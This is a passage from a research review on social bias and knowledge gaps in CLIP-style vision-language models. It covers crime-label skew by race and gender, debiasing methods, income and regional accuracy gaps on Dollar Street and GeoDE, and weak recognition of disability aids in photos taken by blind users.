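| OpenAI, 400M | large | 0.23 | 0.20 | 5.28 | 1.54 |
| LAION, 400M | small | 0.45 | 1.86 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| LAION, 400M | large | 2.18 | 3.10 | 2.76 | 2.18 |
| LAION, 2B | small | 1.07 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.34 |
| LAION, 2B | large | 2.65 | 1.24 | 4.02 | 4.64 |

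Increasing the training data from 400 million to two billion LAION pairs raised the skew in six of the eight comparisons. Al Sahili and colleagues call the direction uniform, but the skew rose in only 14 of 24 comparisons when their tests with flattering and unflattering adjectives are included. Using a larger encoder had a clearer effect with LAION data, raising racial skew for crime labels in all four comparisons. With OpenAI's data, the larger encoder had much less gender skew on both sets of photographs.

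The source of the data also mattered. Among models trained on 400 million image-text pairs, the LAION models had more gender skew than OpenAI's in three of four comparisons and less racial skew in three of four. Al Sahili and colleagues state the reverse in their abstract, but their table does not support that claim.

Each row of the table is a single model, and skew is unstable when rates are low. The large model trained on LAION-400M gave crime labels to only 3% of the FairFace portraits. For example, rates of 1.5% for women and 4.5% for men would give a skew of 2, while 2.5% and 3.5% would give 0.4. OpenAI's large model had far less gender skew on these portraits but gave crime labels to 13% of them.

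Adding languages does not seem to be a simple remedy either. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) audited four multilingual CLIP models in ten languages, and its results contradicted the idea that multilingual training reduces bias.

### Correcting the captions instead of the data

Retraining a model on different data is expensive, so some researchers try to correct bias in models that are already trained. Al Sahili and colleagues tested three methods that change how the model processes text and leave the image encoder unchanged.

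**Bias Prompts** removes the directions that stand for gender or race from the text embeddings. The method embeds phrases such as "male" and "female", puts the resulting vectors into the columns of a matrix A, and multiplies every caption's embedding by

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

If the gender direction is (1, 0), a caption at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (0, 0.8). A further adjustment brings pairs such as "male doctor" and "female doctor" closer together.

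Prompt Array adds a few tokens to the front of a caption and trains them so that a second model cannot predict a person's group from the similarity scores.

**SANER** adds a small layer after the text encoder. The layer learns to place a neutral caption about a "person" equally far from the same caption with "woman" and with "man". It leaves captions that mention a gender unchanged.

None of the three methods worked consistently. On FairFace, Bias Prompts cut the gender skew of OpenAI's small model from 1.19 to 0.11, but racial skew rose from 1.81 to 2.95 and the share of portraits given a crime label rose from 8% to 28%. In OpenAI's large model, the same method raised gender skew on PATA from 0.20 to 3.47.

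The other two methods, which Al Sahili and colleagues tried only on LAION models, did not work consistently across sets of photographs. SANER reduced racial skew for crime labels in all four models on FairFace but in only one of four on PATA. Prompt Array, which was trained partly on FairFace photographs, reduced this skew in both LAION-400M models on FairFace but increased it in all four models on PATA. A developer who tested either method on only one set of photographs could easily overestimate how well it works.

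### Hair colour, cars and misleading cues

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, compared even more models, 194 in all, to test whether models rely on a cue that often accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of pictures it handles worst.

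One of the two tests uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model must decide whether a person is blond, and gender is the misleading cue because most of the blond people are women. Models usually do worst on blond men. The other test, UrbanCars, uses composite pictures. The model must tell city cars such as sedans from country cars such as pickups, and the misleading cues are the background and an added object such as a traffic light or a cow. The hardest pictures include a pickup on a city street beside a traffic light.

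| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change when only model size increases (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The last row comes from 26 comparisons between models that differed only in the size of the encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose in 25 of them, but worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell in 16. Larger models improved mainly where the cues pointed to the right answer. On UrbanCars, model size correlated with accuracy at 0.52 when both cues agreed with the type of car, but at only 0.16 when both were misleading. The correlations for data size were nearly equal in the two cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

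These tests provide little evidence about social bias. UrbanCars tests how models classify vehicles, and CelebA reveals unequal errors by gender only for hair colour. A model could classify every blond man's hair correctly and still match Middle Eastern faces to "terrorist". Social bias can also exist when there is no right answer, as when a model ranks portraits for "criminal". Relying on misleading cues may be one reason a model treats people unequally, but a good score on UrbanCars does not show that it treats them fairly.

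Worst-group accuracy can also be low for other reasons. In one family of models, it fell from 82.4% to 34.4% on UrbanCars with the next larger encoder. Random guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%. The larger model may have classified most cars as the same type, whatever the background.

Sarridis and colleagues recommend selecting training data carefully, because models trained on one curated collection scored 25 points higher on UrbanCars than models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but the models also differed in design. In another comparison from their data, models trained on a filtered and an unfiltered collection, each with about a billion image-text pairs, both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars. On CelebA, the filtered collection led by 81.1% to 52.7%.

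### What the captions say about the people in LAION-400M

If the data matter more than the size of the model, the next step is to find out what the data contain. Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in LAION-400M. They used a detector to locate people and excluded anyone less than 30 pixels wide or high. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample. The researchers trained classifiers on most of the pictures where the models agreed, and used these classifiers to label everyone else. About 42% of the people detected were men and 35% were women.

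The researchers then looked for captions containing any of 63 words about crime. Compared with their share of the whole collection, Middle Eastern people appeared with these captions about three times as often (+206%), men 57% more often and Black people 51% more often, while White and East Asian people appeared 22% less often. Captions for Middle Eastern people were also the most negative. Of those with a clear tone, 40% were negative. Neither the count nor CLIP's training distinguishes suspects from victims, police officers or actors.

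To see how such patterns carry over to models, Girrbach and colleagues took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated two numbers:

1. In the data, they took the pictures whose captions contained the word and which showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.
2. In a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, they measured how much closer the word was to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

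The correlation between the two numbers was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on which photographs the second step used. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation between words, and the results were similar for 12 CLIP models. For two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, trained on related LAION data, a linear fit explained 63% and 64%.

Girrbach and colleagues summarise this by saying that the data predict 60–70% of the gender bias. The figure measures how well the data predict differences between words, not how much of the bias the data cause and how much the model adds. If training doubled the skew of every word, the line would be steeper but would fit just as well, so this test cannot detect uniform amplification. More flexible curves improved the fit by only one to three points. The unexplained 30–40% may also come partly from the data, because a word that rarely appears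 with pictures of women can become associated with them through other words that do.

The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. The link between data and model is therefore hardest to measure for the groups that are rarest in the data.

### What these comparisons can establish about cause

The OpenCLIP models in these studies start from random weights and learn only from image-text pairs, so whatever they associate with a nurse or a criminal very likely comes from those pairs, although the choice of test photographs can distort the measurement. It is much harder to say which property of the data matters and whether changing it would reduce the bias.

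It is hard to tell from comparisons between models whether more data or a larger model reduces bias, because several things change at once. LAION-2B is larger than LAION-400M, but it was also filtered less strictly, and the models trained on it used different training settings. Newer models tend to combine more data with better filtering and finer image patches. The word-by-word analysis avoids this problem because it compares words within one model. But it relies on automatic gender labels, and the classifier sometimes guessed the gender of a mostly hidden person from clothing. If CLIP relies on the same clothing, the two measurements could agree for a reason other than the share of women in the pictures.

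*FairDeDup* (2024) reports a controlled experiment on removing near-duplicate images from LAION-400M. The model trained on the reduced collection was more biased than the one trained on the full collection on some tests and less biased on others. *CLIP The Bias* tested further training on balanced data. This worked well against a model's general preference for one group, but less well against associations between a group and, say, an occupation. Balancing also tended to improve classification but could make retrieval worse.

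## Household photographs from rich and poor homes

Household objects are a better test of knowledge gaps than faces are, because a picture of a stove has the same correct label whoever owns the stove. Researchers often use Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries. It records each household's monthly income, adjusted for the local cost of living. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six object-recognition systems on Dollar Street and found that all six were much less accurate on pictures from low-income homes.

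### CLIP scores by household income

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, ran a similar test on CLIP. Each photograph has one or more of 291 topics, such as "toothbrush" or "get water". The researchers dropped 19 topics that depend on personal opinion, such as "most loved item". They put each of the others into a sentence like "This is a photo of a toilet" and measured its cosine similarity to the photographs with that topic. They then split the photographs by income into four groups of about equal size:

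| Income group | Monthly income | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 (trained on LAION) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | $27–195 | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Lower middle | $195–685 | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| Upper middle | $694–1,998 | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| Rich | $2,001–19,671 | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

All three versions of CLIP gave the poorest group the lowest average cosine similarity, while the two richest groups hardly differed. The gap is small, but CLIP's cos「ines usually fall within a narrow range. Converted to CLIPScore, the ViT-B/32 averages are 0.58 for the poorest homes and 0.64 for the richest.

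The difference is much larger when CLIP has to find the right photographs. For a topic with 100 correct photographs, the researchers took the 100 highest-scoring photographs in the whole collection and counted how many were correct. On this test, CLIP missed 86.5% of the photographs from the poorest group. For toilet paper, it found 7.3% of the photographs from the poorest homes and 86.5% of those from the richest. Of the 199 topics with photographs from all four groups, 137 followed a similar pattern.

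Seven of the ten countries with the lowest share of pictures found were African countries with low average incomes. The ten with the highest share were in the Americas, Europe and Asia, and all were richer except Guatemala, which has a low average income. The results for individual countries are not very reliable because some are based on only one or two homes. For instance, all 45 Canadian pictures come from one household.

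### One word for objects that look different

CLIP probably misses more objects in poor homes because one word covers objects that look different, and its training pictures mostly show one version of them. An electric ceiling light and a kerosene lamp are both light sources. If nearly all the training pictures captioned "light" or "lamp" show electric ones, training moves those words closer to pictures of electric lamps and leaves them further from pictures of kerosene lamps. For the topic "light source in kitchen", CLIP found none of the pictures from the poorest homes and 41.8% of those from the richest.

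If this explanation is right, the income gap should be widest for the objects whose appearance varies most with income. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) tested this on about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures. Annotators marked how each picture differed from three typical pictures of the same object, for example in colour, shape or texture. Accuracy fell three times as much for the quarter of objects that varied most between income groups as for the quarter that varied least. Roofs, for example, varied a lot, while pens hardly varied. However, the typical pictures were mostly those that a recognition network had classified most confidently, so a picture's difference from them partly reflects how hard it is for such a network to classify.

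CLIP's scores for plain labels may understate what it has learned about poor homes. Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2024), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, added countries or income levels to the prompts, and the models did better on pictures from low-income homes. Translating the prompts into other languages did not close the gap. This suggests that the models had learned something about how these objects look but by default associated the plain label with the version found in richer homes, which resembles a bias as much as a knowledge gap.

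CLIP can also give a picture from a poor home a high score for the wrong reason. It responds to single words, so a picture for "get water" scored fairly well if it showed a lake or puddle, even if no one was fetching water.

A filter with a fixed similarity threshold turns a small difference in average scores into a large difference in what it keeps. Suppose the scores of correctly labelled pictures follow a bell curve around the ViT-B/32 averages for the poorest and richest groups, 0.233 and 0.256, with an invented standard deviation of 0.03 in both. A filter would keep these shares:

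| Minimum score | Kept from poor homes | Kept from rich homes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 29% | 58% | 1 : 2.0 |
| 0.28 | 6% | 21% | 1 : 3.6 |
| 0.30 | 1.3% | 7.1% | 1 : 5.6 |

Every picture in this example has the right label, so the filter is wrong whenever it discards one. The stricter it is, the more it favours pictures from rich homes. Real filters for training data score web captions, which are often more specific than "a photo of a lamp", so the pictures they lose will differ from those lost in this example.

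### Photo quality, labels and region

Low image resolution does not seem to explain the gap. Gustafson and colleagues found almost no correlation (below 0.05) between a picture's resolution and whether models recognised the object. In the low-income group, CLIP's mistakes were most associated with unusual texture, partly hidden objects and darker lighting. A dark picture may be the photographer's fault, but it may also show a home with little light, and a model meant for use in such homes has to work on dark pictures.

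Texture seems to be a problem that training can reduce. Annotators marked it as distinctive in 10.2% of the low-income pictures and 2.0% of the high-income ones. Gustafson and colleagues compared a standard recognition network with one trained to rely less on texture. On the low-income pictures marked for texture, the standard network had the right label among its top five guesses 25.2% of the time, compared with 29.3% for the other network.

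A more serious objection is that some labels are wrong or ambiguous. Some pictures labelled "toilet paper" show leaves, grass or newspaper, and a clay pot can be labelled "refrigerator". A low score for such a picture is not a mistake by the model. Gustafson and colleagues found that their annotators disputed 18.1% of the labels, and then showed the disputed pictures to people in several countries. Annotators from the region where a picture was taken rejected the label about as often (49.1%) as those from elsewhere (46.8%), so the disputes did not arise simply because outsiders misunderstood local objects.

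If bad labels caused the whole gap, it should almost disappear for objects whose labels people accept. Comparing these disputes with the retrieval results for CLIP shows that it does not:

| Topic | Annotators rejecting the label | Found, poorest homes | Found, richest homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toilet paper | 88.4% | 7.3% | 86.5% |
| Toothbrushes | 79.3% | 17.0% | 64.4% |
| Armchairs | 70.6% | 24.6% | 66.7% |
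| Showers | 66.3% | 0.0% | 64.9% |
| Books | 15.0% | 21.9% | 78.2% |
| Ceilings | 15.0% | 9.9% | 63.0% |
| Plates of food | 12.3% | 11.0% | 46.2% |
| Fruit trees | 11.8% | 25.7% | 56.2% |

The average gap is 58 points for the four disputed topics and 44 points for the other four. Labels probably make the gap look larger than it is, but CLIP also found far fewer ceilings in the poorest homes, even though "ceiling" means the same thing in any home.

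*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tried to fix the labels by describing what an object is for. "Bed", for example, became "object that provides a place to sleep", which also fits a straw mat. The gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of pictures found shrank by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 points for the newer SigLIP 2. But CLIP found fewer pictures overall, partly because it again responded to single words, returning dishes when the prompt described an object that cleans dishes. Prompts that combined the name and the function worked better, raising results considerably for poorer homes and lowering them only slightly for richer ones.

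The same study estimates that 38.25% of the pictures do not match their topic. This estimate is uncertain because language and vision-language models named most of the objects and also judged the mismatches. If these models fail to recognise objects in poor homes, they will report mismatches where the label was right.

It is harder to separate income from region. Gustafson and colleagues give these numbers of Dollar Street pictures for each combination of the two:

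| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the low-income pictures come from Africa and none come from Europe, so comparing poor homes with rich ones largely means comparing Africa and Asia with the rest of the world. There is some evidence that income matters apart from region. In the 2023 study, Nwatu and colleagues compared CLIP's image embeddings for four topics in Nigeria, Colombia and India. Pictures from poor homes in the three countries tended to resemble each other more than they resembled pictures from rich homes. But three countries and four topics are too few to determine how much of the gap is due to income and how much to region.

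### What worldwide training data changes

Many developers train only on images with English captions, which excludes much of what people outside English-speaking countries photograph and describe. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured the effect by training SigLIP models of the same size on three versions of one web collection: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and pairs in all languages with the captions machine-translated into English. Each model saw 10 billion pairs, and the researchers trained three models on each version. The average results, in percent, were:

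| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE (everyday objects from six world regions) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five languages) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
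| COCO, finding the image for a caption | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

ImageNet and COCO consist mostly of Western pictures, and a developer who looked only at results on them would choose the English data. The model trained on that data sometimes misidentified foreign landmarks as similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto.

Worldwide pictures alone barely improved the results on household objects. Most of the gain on Dollar Street and GeoDE came with translation, probably because the test labels were in English. Translated worldwide data also narrowed the accuracy gap between the poorest and richest homes on Dollar Street, from 32.5 points with English-only data (29.9% versus 62.4%) to 27.4 points.

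Pouget and colleagues then tested whether a model could have both advantages. They trained on translated worldwide data for five-sixths of the run and on English data for the rest. ImageNet accuracy returned to 70.3%, almost the same as with English data throughout. Landmark accuracy was 45.9%, so the model kept about 2 of the 5.6 points that worldwide data had added. Mixing the two datasets equally from the start gave 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks, a better compromise for anyone able to train a new model.

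They also conclude that a model trained first on English data stays behind on the diverse tests, even after further training on worldwide data. Their landmark figures only partly support this. A model that switched to worldwide data for the last third of training reached 49.2% on landmarks, almost the same as a model trained on worldwide data throughout, though its ImageNet accuracy fell to 68.4%. The detailed figures for these mixtures cover only landmarks and ImageNet, so they do not show how much of the improvement for poor homes remains.

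### The income gap in newer encoders

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, provide the controlled test of data size that comparisons of LAION-400M and LAION-2B could not. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs in many languages and drew random samples of one billion and 10 billion, so the three datasets differed in size but not in kind. All models trained for the same number of steps, repeating the smaller datasets. The gaps in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street and between regions on GeoDE, in points, were:

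| Encoder | Income gap, 1B pairs | 10B | 100B | Regional gap, 1B pairs | 10B | 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 32.5 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| ViT-L | 29.7 | 29.8 | 30.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| ViT-H (largest) | 32.2 | 33.0 | 32.1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

More training data slightly reduced these disparities on GeoDE, but on Dollar Street the income gap clearly narrowed only in the smallest encoder. Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that more data reduces the disparities. When the training data grew from one billion to 100 billion pairs, the largest encoder's accuracy in identifying where a Dollar Street picture came from, using ten labelled examples per location, rose from 35.4% to 46.3%. Its accuracy in recognising the objects rose only from 50.0% to 52.6%.

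Models do much better on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, and researchers also use it as a reference for judging generated images. Its makers looked for objects likely to differ visibly between regions, such as stoves (*GeoDE*, 2023), but current encoders still recognise about 95% of these objects. *DataComp* (2023) likewise found a smaller gap between the best and worst groups on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. One likely reason is that GeoDE's makers crowdsourced the pictures, which favours people with internet access, whereas Dollar Street includes homes without it. A small regional gap on GeoDE is therefore weak evidence that a model works in poor homes.

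*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) shows that reducing one kind of bias need not reduce another. The developers took 10% of the training pairs from non-English web pages and filtered the data to reduce social bias. In the ViT-L version, the share of random images that the model matched to "men" rather than "women" fell from about 85% to 57%. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but the income gap only shrank from 32.0 to 31.1 points. Across all the SigLIP 2 models, the gap ranged from 28.1 to 33.3 points. Tschannen and colleagues describe the benefit by income as very minor or absent.

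Results in *STAMP* (2026) suggest that better model designs do not solve the problem either. The paper introduces a method for predicting how well image models will do on unfamiliar data and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. The models the method rated highest were more accurate for all income groups, but gained more points on the richer homes. The sample covered only homes with incomes from $210 to $1,841 a month, so it left out the poorest.

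The income gap in these newer encoders is still around 30 points, about as large as in the English-only models of *No Filter*. Training may be unable to remove some of this gap, because a model that correctly recognises leaves in a photo is marked wrong when the label is "toilet paper". It is hard to estimate how much of the gap this explains until someone repeats the comparison with corrected labels.

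## Photographs taken by blind people and images of disability aids

Disability, like income and geography, can be a source of knowledge gaps. Few people in any country post pictures of braille displays, and people who use these devices often cannot check the photographs they take. Many blind people now use apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI to describe their photographs, and they have no easy way to notice when a description is wrong.

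### 25 versions of CLIP compared

Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested CLIP on two collections from blind and low-vision people, ORBIT and VizWiz-Classification, and on two standard test sets of Flickr pictures, MS-COCO and Open Images. For ORBIT, 67 people recorded 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects. The "Clean" videos show an object alone, and the "Clutter" videos show it among other things. VizWiz-Classification contains 8,900 photographs from an app that answers questions about pictures.

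CLIP classified the images in each collection by choosing among the same number of randomly drawn labels. Averaged over 25 versions of CLIP, accuracy was 15.0 points lower on the pictures taken by blind and low-vision people. The gap was smallest (6.7 points) for the largest encoder, trained on LAION-2B, and widest (22.8 points) for a small encoder trained on 14 million image-text pairs.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. ORBIT's participants named their own objects, so its labels include "my braille displat" and "p939411 white cane", whereas MS-COCO uses 80 common categories.

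### Objects that captions rarely mention

Massiceti and colleagues sorted ORBIT's objects into 431 everyday objects and 55 disability objects, 42 of which they considered exclusive to blind and low-vision people. The sorting was rough, since the 42 include hearing aids and dog poo, and they counted one white cane as an everyday object.

CLIP then had to pick the right label from 20, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. When the object was alone, CLIP recognised 58.9% of everyday objects, 41.8% of disability objects and 36.5% of exclusive disability objects. In cluttered scenes, the figures were 50.9%, 25.8% and 22.6%. Braille notetakers, talking-book players and liquid level indicators, which signal when a cup is nearly full, had some of the worst results. Models trained on more data did better on both everyday and disability objects, but the gap between the two kinds of object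 stayed about the same.

The likely reason is that captions rarely mention these objects. The researchers searched the captions of LAION-400M, LAION-2B and a third large collection for names of the objects in ORBIT. Per search term, the captions mentioned everyday objects 16 to 17 times as often as disability objects.

That ratio understates the problem, because 96% of the disability matches in LAION-400M were for glasses. The search terms for glasses included "glass" and "frame". Without glasses, the ratio is about 400. Guide canes had 21 matches and braille devices had 4. LAION-2B has nearly six times as many captions, but only 79 matches for guide canes and 8 for braille devices.

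The absolute counts look too low to include every mention. "Car" and "vehicle" together have only 22,867 matches in LAION-400M, while "home" appears 2.4 million times in another of the study's tables. The search may have counted each distinct phrase only once. If so, the real imbalance is probably greater, since common phrases are repeated more often.

### Faults in the photographs

Massiceti and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each fault in a picture changed CLIP's chance of being right, with the other faults held constant. The table averages their results over the 25 models:

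| Fault | Share of ORBIT Clean | Effect (points) | Share of VizWiz | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 33% | −11 | 38% | −1 |
| Rotation or odd viewpoint | 16% | −9 | 17% | −8 |
| Partly hidden object | 13% | −9 | 2% | −14 |
| Bad lighting | 4% | −23 | 9% | −3 if too bright, −5 if too dark |
| Bad framing | 59% | +4 | 55% | −1 |

Participants in ORBIT started each video with the camera close to the object, so the object was easy to recognise even if part of it was outside the frame. This is the only reason bad framing seems to help in ORBIT.

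Except for bad lighting, the picture faults generally reduced accuracy no more for disability objects than for everyday ones. The drop from a fault therefore mostly adds to the drop for disability objects. In equally good pictures, accuracy was 29 points lower for exclusive disability objects than for everyday objects, and partly hiding the disability object lowered it by another 7 points.

Multiplying each effect by its frequency gives a rough estimate of how much it lowers average accuracy. On ORBIT Clean, blur, odd viewpoints, hidden objects and bad lighting together lower it by about 7 points. The exclusive disability objects lower it by only about 2 points, because they appear in just 8% of the frames. An average over all pictures can therefore hide a model's failure on the objects that matter most to blind users.

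### Colours and materials

Blind people often describe objects by touch. To test how well CLIP handles descriptions of material, Massiceti and colleagues labelled 208 ORBIT objects with a colour and a material. CLIP was 7.1 points more accurate with colour descriptions such as "yellow mug" than with material descriptions such as "plastic cup". Per search term, colours appear about four times as often as materials in the captions of the three training collections.

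Rarity in the captions may be only part of the explanation. Many household objects are plastic, so "plastic" often fits several of the 20 options, while a colour is more likely to identify just one.

This objection does not apply to the similarity scores, because each one compares a picture with a single description. Converted to CLIPScore, they averaged 0.60 on ORBIT Clean for the object's name alone, 0.63 with the colour added and 0.60 with the material added. In cluttered scenes, adding the material lowered the average from 0.57 to 0.55, and adding the colour made almost no difference. Tuning a captioning program to raise CLIPScore would therefore do little to make it mention that a mug is ceramic, even if a blind user would find that helpful.

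### Systems that use CLIP as a component

The researchers also tested three systems built on CLIP, using ten disability objects and ten everyday objects. Each group contained the five objects CLIP had recognised best and the five it had recognised worst.

OWL-ViT, which draws a box around a named object, found six of ten everyday objects in all nine test pictures, but only three of ten disability objects. CLIPSeg, which marks the pixels that belong to an object, had confidence scores about half as high for disability objects as for everyday ones. The image generator DALL-E 2 produced the right object in 74 of 80 images for everyday objects and 18 of 80 for disability objects.

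None of DALL-E 2's images for "guide cane" was correct, and some showed walking sticks, which look and work differently. According to *Harm is not Universal* (2026), a blind person extends a guide cane forward to sense changes in ground level. For "Victor Reader Stream", a talking-book player, DALL-E 2 produced images of books and rivers.

CLIP may not be the only cause of these errors. The developers of all three systems trained additional parts on other images, which may also have included few guide canes.

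### What five example photographs can fix

If a model does not know what an object looks like, a user or developer can show it some examples. Massiceti and colleagues averaged the embeddings of five pictures of each object:

prototype = (E(x₁) + E(x₂) + E(x₃) + E(x₄) + E(x₅)) / 5

CLIP then assigns a new picture to the object with the nearest prototype, without using the text encoder. The researchers compared this with two methods that add GPT-4's descriptions of the objects to their labels. The table shows the better of the two:

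| | Clean: disability | Clean: everyday | Gap | Clutter: disability | Clutter: everyday | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4 description | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Five pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

Five pictures per object nearly closed the gap for objects shown alone. The image encoder could evidently distinguish these objects, but CLIP had not learned which words go with them. In cluttered scenes, the gap remained at 14 to 15 points even with 40 pictures per object. The method worked much worse for models trained on fewer than 100 million image-text pairs.

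Each object in ORBIT belongs to one participant, so the five pictures probably showed the same cane that appeared in the test. Testing on the same cane is realistic for an app that learns to find its user's belongings, but it does not show that five pictures would teach a model to recognise other people's canes.

Photographs that are hard to read need a different remedy from gaps in a model's knowledge. A model that can identify a brand of soup in clear photographs may still misread a blurred label, and training it on more clear, captioned pictures of soup cans would probably not help much. Massiceti and colleagues suggest that apps could warn users about bad lighting, or add artificial blur to the example pictures used for people who often take blurred photographs, but they did not test either idea.

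### Generative models as assistants

Generative models have the same two problems. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) had seven open models name the objects in 1,036 ORBIT videos, and a language model graded the answers. Accuracy was 52% to 70% on everyday objects and 21% to 44% on assistive ones.

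They also gave eight models computer-generated images of braille to transcribe. On a 0-to-100 scale that measures overlap with the correct text, Qwen2-VL scored 73.8 and none of the others scored above 9.9. Further training on braille raised Llama 3.2's score from 8.5 to 86.4, and about 30,000 examples were enough for most of the gain. This gap was fairly easy to close once someone had made the training data.

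*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how models handle poor photographs. The researchers collected 1,859 photographs of packaged products taken by blind people, and kept only those in which they could identify the product. The best of four models was 98% accurate on clear photographs. On photographs with faults such as blur or rotation, GPT-4.1 did best, with 75% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 69% when a photograph had several faults. The products were ordinary groceries and household goods that people could recognise in the photographs, so most of this drop is probably due to the models' difficulty with bad photographs. Newer models may do better.

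Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use such tools. One reported that an app had identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband is severely allergic. More than 45% said they mostly or always relied on AI alone to read medication labels, and more than half said they rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. Many apps comment on a photograph's quality, but only six respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a photograph had failed.

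A model can also respond that it cannot answer a question. Karamolegkou and colleagues asked seven models about things that did not appear in a video, such as the text on a parcel. The models handled at most 18% of these questions correctly and usually made up an answer. Prompting them to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some then refused to answer questions they could have answered. *VIABench* (2026), a test based on videos by blind people, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were better than open models at rejecting such questions. The open models also gave advice that a blind person could not follow.

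CLIP-based scores are poorly suited to detecting these errors. Garg and colleagues decided against CLIPScore partly because a bad photograph can distort the score. Karamolegkou and colleagues used a variant of CLIPScore that also takes human captions into account. They then checked 100 captions from the two highest-scoring models on culture-related photographs and found that about a third were accurate but too generic, leaving out details such as the name of a symbol.

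### Image libraries made by disabled people

Image generators also tend to leave disabled people out or depict them badly. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (Tian, Fan and Zavolokina, 2026) found persistent imbalances in how Stable Diffusion XL and DALL-E 3 depict disability. Ottobock's *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026) cites a study of 444 generated images of people in 37 occupations, none of whom had a visible disability. If 1% of workers had a visible disability and the images reflected that rate, the chance of seeing none in 444 images would be about 1%.

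Ottobock, a German maker of prostheses, published a collection of about 800 images on July 22, 2026 to help correct this. It has two parts, one for arms and one for legs. More than 60 people contributed material. Prosthesis users decided what good representation looks like, then selected the images and described each one. Microsoft provided the software, and the platform Hugging Face hosts the files. The collection is free, but users must register and agree to terms of use, according to Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing*.

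So far, the benefits of this collection have only been announced. Ottobock (2026) promised in its American press release that AI systems "will now have accurate representation" of amputees' lives. But a developer must first train a model on the images, which Microsoft's own account, *Dear AI, here's how to portray amputees correctly* (Zerfass, 2026), describes as a future step. In it, Anja Thieme, the Microsoft researcher in charge, says that much smaller training sets can be enough if the data is high-quality. Neither company reported a test of an image generator trained on this collection.

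For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), Microsoft researchers and others worked with three organisations that had each assembled a library of 400 photographs. One library represents blind and low-vision people in Kenya, and the others represent people of short stature in Kenya and the United States. The researchers generated images from the descriptions in each library, and a representative of the community rated up to 300 of them from 1 to 5. They then trained a small vision-language model, the Community Scorer, to predict the ratings.

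The table compares several scores with the same representative's ratings of 90 to 120 new images per community. It gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation:

| Score | Blind people, Kenya | Short stature, Kenya | Short stature, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2, a reward model | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| LLaVAScore, a model judge | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

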